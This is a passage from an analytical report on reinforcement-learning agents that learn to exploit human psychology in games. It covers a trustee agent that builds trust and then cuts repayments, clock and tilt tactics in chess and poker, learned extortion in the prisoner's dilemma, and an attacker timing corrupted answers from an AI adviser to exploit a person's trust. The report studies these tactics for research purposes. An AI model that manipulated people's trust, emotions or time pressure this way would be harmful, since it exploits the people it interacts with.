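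Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the human model to data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. The adversary changed only the order, and the 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made under random order. The analysis left out anyone with 32 or more errors, so the true effect was larger if the adversary pushed some people over that limit.

The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the original data made more mistakes with them. It spread some earlier because clustering them all at the end would probably have kept people alert there.

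Most of this looks like error exploitation, since people's attention fades with or without an adversary, and the adversary only has to wait for lapses. But a long run of common shapes may itself lull people into pressing automatically, in which case the adversary was also causing some of the lapses. A removal test could tell the two apart by retraining the adversary on a human model whose attention fades at the same rate whatever the order of the shapes.

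### Building trust and then cutting repayments

The trust game is closest to the subject of this report because the adversary is an ordinary player with ordinary moves. A person plays ten rounds as the investor, and the adversary plays the trustee. Each round, the investor receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and chooses how many to send to the trustee. The amount sent is tripled, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

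If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning half costs the trustee 15. Each extra unit the investor sends in a later round is worth 3 to a trustee who keeps everything, so returning half is profitable if it raises later investments by more than 5 units in total. In the last round, there are no later investments to raise, so the trustee earns the most by returning nothing.

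The data for the human model came from 232 people who played as investors and received random repayments. They generally invested more after getting a larger share back. Dezfouli and colleagues then trained two adversaries, MAX and FAIR, against this model. MAX maximised its own earnings over the ten rounds, and 209 people played against it. FAIR tried to make the two players' total earnings equal, and 155 people played against it.

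MAX learned to repay generously at the start, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and return nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little in an early round, it sent back as much as 75% to encourage them. It earned significantly more from real people than FAIR or random repayment did, though slightly less than it had from the model.

By the definitions used here, this is state exploitation. The adversary, which was rewarded only for money, learned it from a model of human choices, and it then worked against people. All four conditions for it were present. The adversary had a move that affected trust, and the network's memory recorded how people's investments responded to repayments. Higher investments left people worse off when the repayments stopped, and training covered all ten rounds, so the adversary could recover the money it gave up early on.

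Generous early repayments alone don't identify an exploiter, because FAIR made them too. An investor who sends *x* units ends the round level with the trustee if the trustee returns a share

(4*x* − 20) / 6*x*

of what it received. That is a third when *x* is 10 and a half when *x* is 20. When *x* is below 5, even a trustee that returns nothing earns less than the investor, so no repayment can equalise the round. FAIR therefore repaid a lot early on to raise investments, then adjusted its repayments to even out the totals. For several rounds an onlooker might have had trouble telling the two adversaries apart.

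MAX may not have exploited anything peculiar to people. An unemotional investor who only used past repayments to predict future ones would also have sent more after a generous start. Dezfouli and colleagues recorded choices but didn't measure emotion, so their data can't show whether people felt trust, or anger when the repayments stopped. If another adversary trained against such an unemotional investor learned the same sequence and earned as much from people as MAX did, we wouldn't need human feelings to explain the tactic.

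Collecting data with random repayments probably helped MAX work on real people, because it showed how people respond to repayments of every size. Johanson and Bowling similarly got a better poker model from games against the erratic program Probe. Longer patterns are still rare in such data. If all five repayments were equally likely, the chance of three rounds at 75% or more followed by three at 25% or less would be 0.4%, so about one of the 232 people would have seen that pattern in the first six rounds. The network therefore had to extrapolate how people react when a partner they trust starts repaying little. Its predictions were evidently good enough for games of ten rounds with at most a few dollars at stake.

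Longer games would depend more on that extrapolation. When an adversary fails, Dezfouli and colleagues propose adding the new games to the data, refitting the human model, retraining the adversary and repeating. They expect this process to converge in most cases but haven't proved it.

### When people notice

People can also change how they play once they realise that an opponent is predicting them. Penny matching, the heads-or-tails game described earlier, is a simple way to study this because a program can come out ahead only if people are predictable. Tian and colleagues cite a machine built by D. W. Hagelbarger in the 1950s that won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds. That is only 53.3%, but it is more than six standard errors above 50%.

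Tian and colleagues' own program won 27 of 30 matches. If every match were a coin flip, a result at least that good would happen about four times in a million. The program keeps up with a changing opponent because its model of the person is small. The simplest player in the model expects the opponent to repeat the last choice, and with only two choices, the predictions repeat every four levels of reasoning. After a win or a loss, the program only needs to identify which of two groups of levels the person is in. Four numbers describe how likely the person is to stay in a group, and a program can estimate them during a short match.

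Cyber-defence games add deliberate deception. In a deceptive signalling game, a defender can display a warning that a computer is guarded when it isn't. Suppose the defender has 30 computers and can guard 10. An attacker gains 10 points by attacking an unguarded computer and loses 10 by attacking a guarded one. Without warnings, attacking at random earns 3.3 points on average. If the defender puts warnings on the 10 guarded computers and 9 unguarded ones, attacking a computer with a warning loses about half a point on average, so a rational attacker leaves all 19 alone.

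This is the same calculation as bluffing in poker, and it requires no model of human behavior. A model becomes useful if real attackers ignore warnings, or stop believing them after discovering a false one. The defender could then use it to choose how many false warnings to show each attacker. In *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, Veksler, Buchler and colleagues (2020) cite Cranford and others for the argument that tracking individual attackers in real time could improve considerably on standard game theory.

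Veksler and colleagues tested a simpler kind of tracking on people. In their game, which has no warnings, the person chooses one of four attacks 50 times, and a program chooses one of four defences. The program keeps an estimated value *U* for each attack. Whenever the person uses an attack and gets a result *R*, the program changes that attack's value by

α(*R* − *U*),

where α is the speed of learning. It uses these values to predict the person's next attack and picks the best defence against it. A more elaborate version also fits α to each person.

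The two programs did modestly better than guessing, which would find the best defence 25% of the time. The simpler program improved on that by about 7 percentage points and the more elaborate one by about 5. Both models predicted people better when they faced a defender that made no predictions, which suggests that people adapted to being predicted.

Five of the 40 people who faced the elaborate version made the predicted choice in at most two of the last 20 games. Veksler and colleagues take this as a sign that some people had worked out what the program would expect and did the opposite. This is weak evidence, since three or four people would make the predicted choice that rarely if all 40 chose at random.

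A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of adaptation. The defender made no predictions for 30 games, then switched to the elaborate program for the last 20. The table compares how many of the 40 people in each group were predictable in those 20 games, meaning the program predicted at least 40% of their choices.

| Defender in the first 30 games | Predictable people |
|---|---|
| Elaborate prediction program | 10 |
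| Random mixture of defences | 25 |
| One fixed strategy | 32 |

Hiding the ability to predict made people much easier to predict later. The fixed strategy may also have contributed, because it let people find an attack that worked and get used to it. During those 30 games, that defender chose the best defence less often than it would have by guessing. Like MAX's early repayments, this loss sets up a later gain, and it is worthwhile only if enough of the important games come at the end.

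The researchers designed this delay themselves. For an agent to learn it, the human model would have to include people noticing that they are predictable and changing their play. The update rule above doesn't include this. A network fitted to games against defenders that never predict anyone wouldn't include it either, so an agent trained on that network would start exploiting people from the first game and reveal that it was doing so.

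### Centaur as a training opponent

Dezfouli and colleagues had to fit a new network for every task. A general model of human behaviour could save that work, and the best-known candidate is Centaur. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) describes it as a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1, trained further on more than 10 million human choices from over 160 psychology experiments. Centaur often predicts people's behaviour better than specialised models.

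As with the simulated robots, a model can predict well and still be a poor training simulator. During training, Centaur would base each choice on a history that included its own earlier choices, so small errors could build up.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur both as a predictor and as a simulator. One test was a card-sorting task in which the correct rule changes and people have to adapt. When Centaur generated its own choices, it stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones substantially more often than people do. An adversary trained against it might learn to change the rules constantly, which would work much better on Centaur than on people.

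The nearest thing to an adversary trained against Centaur seems to be a search for psychological theories. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had language models propose theories of how people choose between two products, design experiments to tell the theories apart, and revise whichever theory did worse. Centaur took the place of human participants throughout the search. The researchers then compared the two final theories with data from ten experiments on people.

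Both predicted the human choices far better than the two textbook theories that the search started from. The better one had a mean squared error of 0.021, against 0.110 and 0.161 for the textbook theories. Theories from an earlier search that used people reached 0.018, although they had the advantage of coming from the same ten experiments.

So optimising against Centaur can produce a result that also holds for people. But Jagadish and colleagues give three reasons why their task suited Centaur: the experiments were close to ones in its training data, participants never learned whether a choice was right, and each choice was independent of the last. They note reports that Centaur's choices differ from people's when one choice depends on earlier ones. Trust games and tilt both consist almost entirely of this kind of dependence.

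The search also needed less accuracy from the simulator than training an adversary would. Centaur only had to be accurate enough to show which of two plausible theories was better. Training an adversary would also favour moves that work only because Centaur mispredicts what people would do.

Computing time is another obstacle. The theory search used about 120,000 simulated choices and took roughly 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Dezfouli and colleagues played 2,000 simulated games of 100 choices each time they evaluated an adversary for the choice task, and they ran 162 evaluations to choose the best settings. At the theory search's pace, a single evaluation with Centaur would take about 40 hours. Simulating many people at once or using a smaller model would cut the time. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists several newer alternatives, including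 Be.FM, Socrates and HumanLLM, which draw on behavioural science papers, social surveys and social media respectively. Those sources may contain more evidence about people's opinions than about how they react to a partner's last move.

The trust game allows a first test without recruiting people. A researcher could train a trustee against Centaur and then have it play against the three-unit network fitted to the 232 investors. If the trustee earned far less against that network, it would probably have learned Centaur's quirks, and there would be little point in recruiting people to play against it.

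## Time pressure

Time pressure should be the easiest part of a player's situation to include in a human model, because a chess clock shows exactly how much time each player has left, while trust and anger have to be inferred from play. It is perhaps also the easiest for an agent to learn to change. But the chess engines with the best results against people trained against opponents that had no clock.

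### What an agent would need

In a timed chess game, each player has a fixed amount of time for all their moves and normally loses if it runs out. Many games also add a few seconds for each move, called an increment. To use the clock against someone, an agent needs to see the person's clock to judge how much pressure they are under, and its own to judge how long it can calculate. It also needs to control something that affects the person's clock, such as the difficulty of the position or the speed of its own replies.

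The human model has to predict how long the person will think, so that the simulated clock can run down, and its choices have to get worse when little time is left. If the person has *C* seconds left, thinks for *t* seconds and receives an increment of *i* seconds, they start the next move with *C* − *t* + *i* seconds. The clock is part of *m*, the person's condition. An agent that chooses a move because it makes the person think longer is using state exploitation.

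Suppose a person is winning but needs 20 more moves, with 40 seconds left and no increment. The engine can play a routine move that takes 2 seconds to answer or a puzzling one that takes 12. After the routine move, the person has 2 seconds for each of the other 19 moves. After the puzzling one, they have about 1.5. If the chance of throwing away the win is 2% a move at the slower pace and 3% at the faster one, the chance of at least one such mistake over those 19 moves rises from 32% to 44%, even if the person answers the puzzling move correctly.

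The engine could lose up to 12 percentage points elsewhere to get that delay. If the person needed only two more moves, they would have 14 seconds for each, and the delay would probably gain the engine nothing.

### How much a shortage of time hurts

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied chess positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved these positions, so it is certain which moves are mistakes. The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. In online games with three minutes for each player, the blunder rate rose sharply as the clock approached zero. When players had more than about ten seconds left, extra time made little difference.

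The danger of the position mattered more than the clock. Anderson and colleagues measured danger as the share of legal moves that are blunders, β. Players rated in the 1500s blundered less often with 8 to 12 seconds left than they did with over a minute left in positions where β was 0.2 higher. A rough formula for the online players puts the blunder rate at

β / (15 − 14β),

which is about 6% when half the moves are blunders and 13% when 70% are. Unless the person is already close to ten seconds, an agent would usually gain more by making the position dangerous than by using up the clock.

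Anderson and colleagues found that players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even when compared with others in the same position. This is probably because people think longest when they don't know what to do. A model of human play that represented long thinking as a cause of blunders would predict that hurrying people improves their play. An agent trained against that model would learn to leave its opponents plenty of time to think.

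In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) looked at whole games rather than endgames. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. People lost an average of 60 per move with more than half their time left, and 136 with less than 5% left. In a three-minute game, 5% is nine seconds, close to where the blunder rate began to climb in the earlier study.

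Dziwniel and Lu also built a human model that takes the clock as an input. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, the blunder rate was 11.6% for the players and 11.4% for the model. When the researchers kept the same positions but changed the model's inputs to show plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%. According to the model, about four fifths of these blunders would have happened anyway. This result shows only how the model responds to the clock. Players who run short of time may have been struggling all game, and only an experiment that assigned clock times at random could separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of struggling.

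### Models that predict thinking time

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program trained on 91 million Lichess games. Allie predicts people's moves, when they will resign and how many seconds they will think. It searches more continuations where it predicts a person would think longer. With this method, its strength in online games was within 49 rating points of its opponents' on average.

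Allie would make a poor training opponent for clock tactics. Zhang and colleagues gave it the game's time limits as an input but not the time remaining, so it predicts the same thinking time whether the player has two minutes left or five seconds. It also predicts only a single number, which would be the same for a player who always takes 5 seconds and one who takes 1 second nine times in ten and 41 seconds otherwise, because both average 5 seconds. With 30 seconds left, only the second player risks losing on time on the next move.

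The model by Dziwniel and Lu has neither problem. Its inputs are the time limits, the time left on both clocks, and how long the last eight moves took. For each possible move, it gives a probability for every whole number of seconds of thinking time up to 120, and a single probability for all longer times. The table compares its average predictions, in seconds, with those of a version trained without the clock.

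| Share of time left | People | With the clock | Without the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| 20–50% | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 5–20% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Under 5% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

A simulated person who thought for three seconds when real people take one would lose on time far too often. An agent trained against it would learn to stall until the clock ran out, and would then do worse than expected against people who speed up when time is short.

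Dziwniel and Lu describe another recent model, UniMaia-Aux, that can take the remaining time as part of a text prompt. Nobody appears to have trained a game-playing agent against either model. Both would also have to predict how people respond to an opponent that answers hard positions instantly for a whole game, which few humans do.

### Three tactics an agent could find

The table shows whether current training meets each of the four conditions for learning state exploitation. The chess rows refer to the Leela odds networks, and the poker row refers to agents trained against a model of an opponent's betting.

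| Tactic | Agent can do it | Human model includes the effect | Later choices get worse | Training covers enough of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with many plausible moves | Yes | No | For people, not for the model | Yes |
| Instant replies | No | No | For people, not for the model | Yes |
| Bets that need long calculation | Yes | No | Unclear | No, if each hand is a separate game |

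*Positions with many plausible moves* use up a person's time because there are more moves to compare. Leela already steers towards complicated positions, but it would do so without any clock, because people make more mistakes in them. The moves that cause mistakes are usually also the ones that use up time. An exception is a move that leads to a position with ten equally good replies, where a person might spend twenty seconds choosing but can't go wrong. An agent that exploits only errors has no reason to seek that position, but one that has learned to use up time might even give up a small advantage to reach it.

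*Instant replies* stop people from thinking while they wait. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the engine generally averaged one to two seconds a move, according to Leela Chess Zero. Over 70 moves, that gave its opponents 70 to 140 seconds of thinking time beyond their own three minutes. Replying instantly would remove that extra time, but the engine would calculate less.

Leela can't learn to make that trade because its networks only choose moves. The volunteers set its pace by limiting how much it searches. In *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, a forum discussion that Blass started, Kaufman says that moving two of the bots to a faster computer let them search up to 50% more positions in about the same time per move. The team could have used the extra speed for faster replies instead.

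*Bets that need long calculation* would matter in poker if players had a single time allowance for a whole session. Professionals sometimes spent five minutes on one of Libratus's huge bets, and under that rule they would have had less time for later hands. When an equilibrium strategy mixes between two bet sizes, both earn the same on average, so the agent could pick the one that takes longer to answer and lose nothing at first. An observant opponent could eventually exploit the change in the mix, but a frozen human model would never adapt to it. Training would therefore favour the bet that takes longer to answer, even if using up the opponent's time helped only slightly. This would happen only if the human model included thinking time and each training episode lasted many hands.

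### Faster games against Leela

People do much worse against Leela when they have less time. The Leela Chess Zero project reported in 2024 that Leela's results without a queen corresponded to a rating between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time control. It puts Leela's rating without a rook at 2909 in blitz against some of the world's best players, compared with 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela moved at blitz speed in both, so the gap of nearly 600 points comes mainly from how the people played.

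Kaufman notes that the usual estimate for the difference between blitz and slow chess is about 500 points, and suggests that piece odds widen it. The 88 points above that estimate are weak evidence for his suggestion, because with only 59 blitz games and 31 slow ones, the standard error of the gap is about 70 points. Twelve of the 17 players who faced rook odds in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, and their ratings may have lagged behind their strength. If so, Leela played above 2321 there, and the true gap is smaller.

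Small differences in thinking time matter in blitz. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the Leela Chess Zero project found that its engine performed over 100 rating points better at the faster time limits than at three minutes plus one second a move. Over a 70-move game, people had 180 to 200 seconds at the faster limits and 250 at the slower one. But most of the slower games came after players had practised at the faster limits, so practice explains part of the difference.

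None of this is evidence that Leela learned to put people in time trouble. Any engine that plays equally well at every speed will do better against people who have to hurry. In the discussion that Kaufman opened, one regular opponent describes the bot's "uncanny ability" to play a run of fast moves that need accurate calculation when only seconds remain. Leela had probably been moving that fast all game, and the opponent noticed once he could no longer keep up.

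In the discussion started by Blass, one poster attributes to Kaufman a comment that the bot doesn't consider time or who it is playing. If the opponent had no increment and too little time left to deliver checkmate, the bot would gain a little by refusing every draw by repetition. An agent that had learned even the simplest clock tactics would refuse those draws.

Blass guesses that people make more one-move blunders in very fast games and more subtle positional mistakes in slower ones, though he hasn't tested it. Kaufman replies that the team could in theory train a separate network for each time control, against imitations of people playing at that speed, but that the benefit wouldn't justify the work. Such a network would learn which mistakes hurried people make, but it couldn't learn to hurry them unless the imitations also had a clock and its moves could make them use up their time.

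### A removal test for the clock

A removal test would compare agents trained with and without a clock. The existing Leela networks can serve as the agents without one. The test still needs an agent trained against a human model whose thinking time depends on the position and on how fast the agent replies.

A third agent would help to explain any difference between the first two. Its simulated opponent would run short of time as often as before and still play worse when that happened, but the opponent's thinking times would be drawn at random from games at the same stage with a similar amount of time left. The agent therefore could not make its opponent use up the clock faster. If only the agent with the full model gives up good positions to make people think longer, it has learned to cause time trouble. If that agent and the third both play sharper moves once the clock is low, they have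 learned to profit from time trouble, which is error exploitation.

A quicker check, using a method from Dziwniel and Lu, would be to give a trained agent the same position several times and change only the opponent's clock. If the agent chooses the same move whether the opponent has 170 seconds left or 10, it isn't using the clock in that position.

### Choosing when to act

An agent can also exploit timing without changing how much time anyone has. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) consider an attacker who can corrupt some of an AI adviser's answers and must choose which. The simulated person follows the adviser while their trust in it is above a threshold, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. The adviser is normally wrong 20% of the time and the person 10%.

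The table applies Fan and colleagues' formulas to ten tasks, assuming that corrupted answers are always wrong. The last row also assumes that the person starts trusting the adviser again after the fourth task.

| Tasks attacked | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| First | 1.9 |
| Last | 2.8 |
| First two | 1.9 |
| Last two | 2.7 |
| First and last | 3.3 |

A second attack straight after the first achieves nothing because the person has stopped listening, but waiting lets trust recover. Fan and colleagues simulated every number of attacks from zero to ten, and the most damaging plan had only two.

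No people took part, and the attacker knew exactly how the simulated person's trust worked. The formulas also assume that trust depends mostly on the latest answer, but the simulation gives earlier trust a weight of 0.8. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary is better evidence that manipulating timing works on people, since it caused more errors just by changing when the rare shapes appeared.

In chess, an agent could exploit time pressure by saving a complicated move until the opponent has ten seconds left. To learn this, an agent would need to see the opponent's clock and train against a model that plays worse when time is short. Even a simulated clock that ran down at a fixed rate could be enough, since the model wouldn't need to predict thinking time accurately.

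## Tilt and intimidation

Game records can include clock readings but not players' anger, so researchers have to ask players about tilt or infer it from how they play after a loss. So far, the two methods give rather different impressions of how much tilt matters.

### What poker players report

Most evidence on tilt in poker comes from questionnaires. Moreau, Chauchard and colleagues (2020) surveyed 291 online players for *Tilt in Online Poker* and described tilt as something most players have experienced.

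*New Perspectives on Emotional Processes and Decision Making* (Palomäki, 2013) brings together four studies. In the first, with 60 players, tilt tended to begin with a feeling that a loss was unfair, and the players then tried to win back money they felt was rightfully theirs. In a survey of 417 players, those who were more upset by losing also reported worse tilt.

Experienced players took losses more calmly, yet they reported more severe tilt. They may have had more opportunities to tilt because they had played more hands. An experienced player who tilts once in 2,000 hands will tilt five times in 10,000 hands, while a newer player who tilts once in 500 hands will tilt twice in 1,000.

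*Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* examines actual play instead of questionnaire answers, which can't show how much worse anyone played. It finds that experienced players typically become less cautious after losing a big pot. It attributes this to the hope of getting lucky cards that will erase the loss, which doesn't require anger. An agent could profit from the looser play whatever its cause. But if the cause is a wish to break even, insulting the player would achieve nothing, because only a large loss produces that wish.

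*The Influence of Anger on Strategic Cooperative Interactions* (Castagnetti, Massaro and Proto, 2021) provides the best evidence that anger itself makes people play worse. The experimenters made some participants angry while they played a repeated game against each other, and the angry participants used worse strategies and earned less. This result supports one of the four conditions for learning state exploitation, that the changed state makes later choices worse. The experiment doesn't show that an opponent could cause the anger through ordinary moves.

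### Losing streaks in chess

Online chess players often start a new game within minutes of losing one, so tilt should be easy to see in their results. *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (Gee, Seese and colleagues, 2025) studied games on Lichess in which each player had one minute for all their moves. The data included over 590,000 games by 36 players rated between 1700 and 1900, and over 220,000 by 25 grandmasters.

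They estimated each player's chance of winning from the player's usual results, the colour of their pieces, the rating gap and the result of the previous game. On average, the previous result made almost no difference. The result was the same when they used the last ten games instead, or games with three minutes per player. For individuals, the estimated effect of winning rather than losing the previous game ranged from −10 to +12 percentage points, but most estimates were compatible with zero.

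This is strong evidence that an ordinary loss doesn't upset most players, but weaker evidence against occasional tilt. If one loss in twenty tilts a player, and tilt cuts the chance of winning the next game by 10 percentage points, the average loss lowers that chance by only half a point. The study also combines the effects of winning and losing into one number, and treats the next game the same way whether it starts a minute or a week later.

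An agent trained on a model fitted to these games would have little reason to provoke anyone between games. It might still find a few vulnerable players, but only if the model represented individuals rather than a single average player.

### Why losses can look like tilt

Simply comparing results after losses with results after wins would exaggerate tilt, because weaker players lose more. Suppose one player wins 60% of games and another wins 40%, neither tilts, and both play equally often. Together, they win 52% of games that follow a win and 48% of games that follow a loss. The 4-point gap appears only because the weaker player accounts for more of the games after losses. Gee and colleagues avoided this by comparing each player's recent results with that player's own average.

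Tiredness is harder to separate from tilt. A tired player who keeps going is likely to lose several games in a row, even if the losses don't upset them. *The Influence of Social Ties on Performance in Team-based Online Games* (2018) reports that people who played only with friends got worse over a session, and that the decline disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the matches. People playing without friends showed no similarly strong trend. A model given only the last few results could misclassify this kind of decline as anger.

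Poker offers a way to measure how an unlucky loss affects a person's later play. When two players have bet everything with cards still to come, and one has an 80% chance of winning, chance decides whether that favourite loses. Researchers could compare the later play of favourites who lost with that of favourites who won. Tiredness and skill should be similar in both groups, but the losers have less money and may leave the table. Researchers would therefore need to compare later hands with similar amounts of money at stake and record who left.

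### What a simulator would need

To learn about tilt, a model of human players needs data on a sequence of games by the same person, including the results, the size of the losses, the times of play and any breaks. Breaks matter because they may end a bad mood, and because someone who stops playing can no longer make mistakes in the game.

Some game companies and websites already hold records like this. *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (2021) uses data from League of Legends, a game between two teams of five. For each player in each match, the data include the time since the player's last match and the match's place in the session, where a break of 15 minutes starts a new session. The data cover 1.2 million players but only 437,000 matches, an average of fewer than four matches per player, which is too few to learn how most of them respond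 to a run of losses.

The records would also have to show what the opponent did to cause the loss. Losing to a lucky card and losing through an obvious blunder may have different effects. Gee and colleagues suggest that losing on time might affect the next game differently from other losses, and 24% of the grandmasters' one-minute games ended that way.

Physical measurements could add information that game records lack. In Palomäki's laboratory study of 29 people playing poker on a computer, skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was lowest before folding, higher before calling and highest before betting or raising. But arousal before a bet isn't tilt, and a model fitted to these measurements might learn only to associate arousal with betting.

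The most useful data would come from an experiment in which a program provokes randomly chosen players and leaves the others alone. In ordinary play, people may mostly provoke opponents who are already upset. A model trained on such games could then mistake an opponent's existing bad mood for an effect of the provocation.

### Actions that might provoke someone

A human poker player can show a bluff, make a rude comment in the chat, pretend to think for a long time or celebrate a lucky win. Poker agents usually choose only whether to fold, call or raise, and how much to bet.

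Bets can still cause frustration. *Sleep or Play Online Poker?* lists losing a large bet with favourable odds among the events that can set off tilt, along with intimidation by other players. An agent can sometimes inflict such a loss by taking bad gambles, but these lose money on average. Suppose a person bets 100 into a pot of 100, and the agent calls with a 20% chance of winning and no further betting to come. The agent wins 200 one time in five and loses 100 otherwise, an average loss of 40 per call. Each unlucky loss it inflicts therefore costs it 200 on average, so the resulting tilt would have to earn it more than that. The opponent also wins the pot the other four times, which may improve their mood.

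A chess agent that is certain to win could provoke its opponent by promoting several pawns to unnecessary knights before giving checkmate, and would still get the full reward of +1. But if each training episode ends with the game, the agent gains nothing from upsetting the opponent, so training would reinforce the quick win and the insulting one equally. Even if episodes covered a whole series of games, the Lichess results suggest that the benefit of upsetting most people would be small.

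In team games, teammates may cause more frustration than opponents do. *LeagueBot* (2026), which describes a voice companion for inexperienced players, says that repeated defeats and conflict within a team both contribute to tilt. It adds that players respond by muting people who disrupt the team or by taking breaks. An opposing agent can cause defeats, which it is already trying to do, but it has little influence over conflict within the other team. An agent playing as a teammate would have more ways to upset a player, but would normally have less reason to.

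Chat would give agents many more ways to provoke people, but a human model trained only on moves couldn't predict how people would react to messages. Designers who added chat would also have to extend the model to cover those reactions.

### An artificial opponent with moods

The chess program in Resendez Prado (2026), in *Ailed*, could serve as an emotional training opponent. It has a mood on a scale from −100 (stressed) to +100 (overconfident), which it updates after each move in three steps:

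1. It scores the position on five factors, including material and the safety of its king, and subtracts 50 if its king is in check.
2. It converts the total into a target mood.
3. It moves its current mood towards the target, by at most 18% of the distance in the middle of the game and less in the opening and endgame.

Stress makes Ailed's choice of moves less focused. If Ailed gives one move 16 times the probability of another when calm, one stage of the program reduces that ratio to 4 at maximum stress. Resendez Prado tested Ailed in 12,414 games against Maia-2 set to a rating of 1100, and found that stress cut Ailed's score from 50.8% to 30.1%. The mood fades by 20% a day between sessions.

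An agent trained against Ailed could learn odd habits, such as giving pointless checks, because being in check can lower Ailed's mood. If all other factors cancel out, being in check sets the target mood at −76, so a single check in the middle of the game could lower a neutral mood by about 14 points. Whether pointless checks upset real people is unknown, and Resendez Prado says that the study includes no validation with people.

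Resendez Prado studied how Ailed plays but didn't train an agent against it. Doing so would be a worthwhile experiment, because Ailed's mood is a separate rule that is easy to remove or vary at random. The experiment could show whether reinforcement learning discovers provocation when the opponent can be provoked, though not which provocations work on people.

A system that helps players recover from tilt would need similar parts to one that exploits it. *Scalable Psychological Momentum Forecasting in Esports* (2020) proposes, as future work, a model that recognises tilt and a reinforcement learning agent that advises players when to take a break. If such an agent were rewarded for the player's defeats instead of their recovery, it could learn to advise tilted players to keep playing.

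### Intimidation that nobody trained for

A program can frighten people without having learned to. Libratus's overbets may have had this effect, and two other programs may also have unsettled their opponents by accident.

OpenAI Five, a set of programs that learned to play the team game Dota 2 mainly through self-play, posted its estimated chance of winning in the game's chat during exhibition matches. A high estimate could easily discourage a human team. But it couldn't discourage copies of the program, so self-play wouldn't have rewarded using messages as a threat. Any effect on the human players is also a guess, because the matches included no similar teams that didn't see the messages.

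In the usual story about Deep Blue's 1997 match with Kasparov, a fault made the computer play a pointless rook move near the end of the first game, which Kasparov won. He supposedly took the move as a sign that the machine could see extraordinarily far ahead, and this belief supposedly unsettled him in the second game, where he resigned a position that analysts later judged to be a draw. One of the machine's designers made the claim about the fault years later. Kasparov did resign the second game, but the cause is much less certain, since he could have misjudged the position for other reasons.

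If the story is true, an accident intimidated Kasparov. Deep Blue could not learn from his reaction or repeat the accident on purpose. Games where a threat can earn a reward are a better place to look for learned intimidation.

### How a threat can earn a reward

A learned threat works only if the opponent does better by giving in. Two-player zero-sum games rarely meet this condition, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma both players can gain from cooperation.

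In each round, the players independently choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3.

An extortioner makes cooperation the other player's most profitable reply but keeps the larger share of the benefit. For example, an extortioner could always defect after the other player defects, and cooperate five times in seven after they cooperate. The table shows each side's average result per round.

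| How often the other player cooperates | Other player | Extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Half the time | −1.79 | −1.36 |
| Always | −1.57 | −0.71 |

The other player earns more by cooperating more often, but the extortioner gains three times as much from each increase. If both players cooperated every time, they would each score −1. The extortioner threatens to stop cooperating altogether unless the other player accepts the worse share.

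Lu and colleagues note that Press and Dyson discovered strategies of this kind mathematically in 2012. Their own program, M-FOS, found one through training. M-FOS acts to manipulate how another player learns, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) calls shaping. It chooses a strategy for a whole repeated game, the opponent then adjusts its own strategy, and the process repeats 100 times. Its reward is the total over all the games, so a poor early result can be worthwhile if it leads the opponent to learn something useful to M-FOS.

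M-FOS learned something close to extortion against an opponent that always switched to the most profitable reply, and scored −0.71 a round. It scored −0.51 against a simpler program that improved its strategy in small steps. That opponent scored −2.14, worse than it would have if both had defected throughout. M-FOS rewarded cooperation until the opponent learned to cooperate, then switched between extortion and defection, exploiting the time the opponent took to adjust.

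The experiment used no human data, and neither opponent could feel fear. By the definitions used here, the tactic isn't psychological exploitation unless it is used on people. But the experiment shows that a reinforcement learning agent can learn to threaten an opponent if the opponent adapts and the reward covers a long enough period.

Threats can also backfire badly. Lu and colleagues tested several programs on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100. A learning algorithm called LOLA, which anticipates how its opponent will adjust, tended to drive straight to make the other player swerve. It scored 0.94 against a simple learner, but two copies of LOLA playing each other scored −85.96 each.

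### How people respond to extortion

People don't always give in, even when they would earn more by doing so. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The instructions didn't say whether the opponent was a person or a program. Half the students faced a program that used extortion, and half faced a generous one, which let the student earn at least as much as it did. Against either type, students would earn the most by always cooperating.

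| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation, all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Students' cooperation, last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Program's earnings per round | €0.192 to €0.208 | €0.235 to €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs refused to cooperate at all, compared with one of the 30 playing generous programs.

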